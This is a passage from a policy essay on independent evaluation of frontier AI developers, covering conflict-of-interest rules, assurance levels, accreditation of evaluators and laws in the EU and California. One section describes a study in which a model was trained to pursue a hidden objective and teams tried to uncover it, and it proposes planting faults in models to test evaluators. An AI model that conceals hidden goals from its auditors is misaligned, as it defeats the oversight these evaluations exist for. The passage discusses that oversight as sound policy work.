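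AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which could easily include a recent job. METR did disclose that one of its staff was talking to Anthropic about a job, even though it answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. So the general rule helps, but it lets the people with the conflict decide whether it is relevant. A question about employment over a fixed period, such as the past four years, would leave less to their judgement.

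AEF-1 forbids "organizational or financial control" of an evaluator by the developer of the system under test. Read literally, this would let a company owned by OpenAI evaluate Anthropic's models, as long as it disclosed OpenAI's stake. That company would have a reason to judge the models harshly. AI Evaluator Forum's September letter is stricter and says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators. The Forum could close most of this gap by copying that sentence into AEF-1.

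**Family and friends.** Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. He argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal this, though the general rule on conflicts again might. Friendship is harder to define than employment, and if evaluators listed every acquaintance, readers would struggle to find the ties that matter. Evaluators could at least disclose siblings, people they live with and current or former partners who have a financial interest in the developer.

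Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure evaluators face when they hope to be given access again. He is right that disclosure would achieve little, because almost every evaluator would have to disclose the same thing. METR had passed most of the conditions in the table, yet it wrote that its need for good working relationships affected the design of its pilot and how hard it resisted redactions.

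Adan and colleagues make the related criticism that AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation by someone who already has enough access, so it doesn't show whether the evaluator could repeat the work next year. They would also ask whether evaluators can choose what to test without approval, and whether they could lose their access for running a hostile test.

A study of 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes found that evaluators who designed tests without controlling the infrastructure had at most partial independence. In one exercise, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers created tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. METR is much better funded than most of those projects, yet it has the same difficulty at Anthropic, where it can design a test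 but needs the company's systems to run it.

The September letter, published before Bak-Coleman's post, asks for protection from retaliation and concedes that embedded evaluation needs "far more work" than AEF-1 provides. It doesn't guarantee that evaluators will be invited back, which only the developers or a law could do.

### Levels of assurance

AEF-1 sets a minimum, so evaluators can claim to comply whether they barely meet it or go much further. A proposal from January 2026 would instead sort audits of AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels. An AAL-1 audit would cover particular systems over a limited period. At AAL-4, auditors would check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them.

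According to RockCyber, the proposal sets AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. RockCyber advises companies that buy ordinary AI products to ask whether the assessor saw non-public information or only the vendor's marketing, rather than adopt the labels wholesale.

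The difference between a limited and a continuous audit matters because developers often change their models and safeguards. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and ended on 29 October. If the company had switched off a monitoring system on 30 October, the report would still have been accurate about the period it covered, but readers could easily have relied on the report for months afterward.

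No one currently enforces the levels. An insurer or a large customer could insist on AAL-2 before signing a contract, and a regulator could make it a condition for releasing a model. Someone would also have to confirm that the audit reached its stated level, or developers would soon advertise AAL-2 audits much as database companies advertised that they had passed Jepsen.

### Testing the evaluators

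AI companies pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic noted in October 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although her company sells accredited AI assurance and so has a financial interest in the answer.

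Other industries usually rely on accreditation, in which an outside body inspects a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, often against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory can lose its accreditation if its work gets worse. Many laboratories also measure identical samples and compare their results, which can reveal careless work even when a laboratory's paperwork is in order.

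AI evaluators could do something similar with models that have known faults. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could use the model only through an API, without the weights and training data the others had, so the exercise tested the teams' access as well as their skill.

An accrediting body could give each applicant five models, each with a different planted fault. An evaluator that usually finds 60% of such faults would have about an 8% chance of finding all five, so even a small test would expose most weak applicants. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but the test would still measure how well applicants find problems, which neither AMTSO's check nor AEF-1's checklist does.

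Accreditors would also need some agreement on good methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the EU. METR also mentions STREAM, a standard for what companies should report to show that their evaluations were rigorous. It first covered evaluations related to chemical and biological weapons.

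Strict accreditation could do harm if it came too early. Methods for testing AI agents change every few months, and rules based on last year's methods might exclude people who have found better ones. A large auditing firm can also handle the paperwork more easily than a small team with a good idea. The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would accredit auditors and handle their fees, which would give it a great deal of power over evaluators.

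### Legal duties

Few laws require outside evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions. Ninety allow or require self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing both. The strongest requirements for outside checks tend to come from older fields of regulation. In the United Arab Emirates, for instance, the central bank requires annual cybersecurity reviews of companies that supply AI to financial institutions.

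The European Union has gone further with its 2025 code of practice, which commits developers who sign it to have independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. A developer can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could become a large loophole, because a developer might reject every critical evaluator as unqualified. The European Commission has therefore had to consider who counts as qualified and independent, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces a report from a workshop on this question.

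The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, commented on draft rules for such evaluations. Under the draft, the Commission could demand a model's weights, the computers it runs on and every level of access that the developer's employees have. This resembles the access METR has at Anthropic, except that the developer could not refuse.

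California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. The two laws from September 2026 cover the evaluators themselves, through standards and a registry. News From The States reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, while lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

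| Rules | Who enforces them | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AMTSO's standard | AMTSO | It does not confirm the test as compliant |
| AEF-1 | Mainly the evaluator itself | Readers may trust the report less |
| AI Assurance Levels | Nobody yet, though customers, insurers or regulators could | A developer might lose a contract or have to delay a release |
| Accreditation | An accrediting body, such as the proposed clearinghouse | The evaluator loses its accreditation |
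| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's 2025 law | The state's attorney general | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

A law can make a developer hire an outside evaluator, but the developer may look for the most lenient one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Gujarat also required pollution audits, but auditors reported much more honestly only after the regulator changed how they were chosen, paid and checked.
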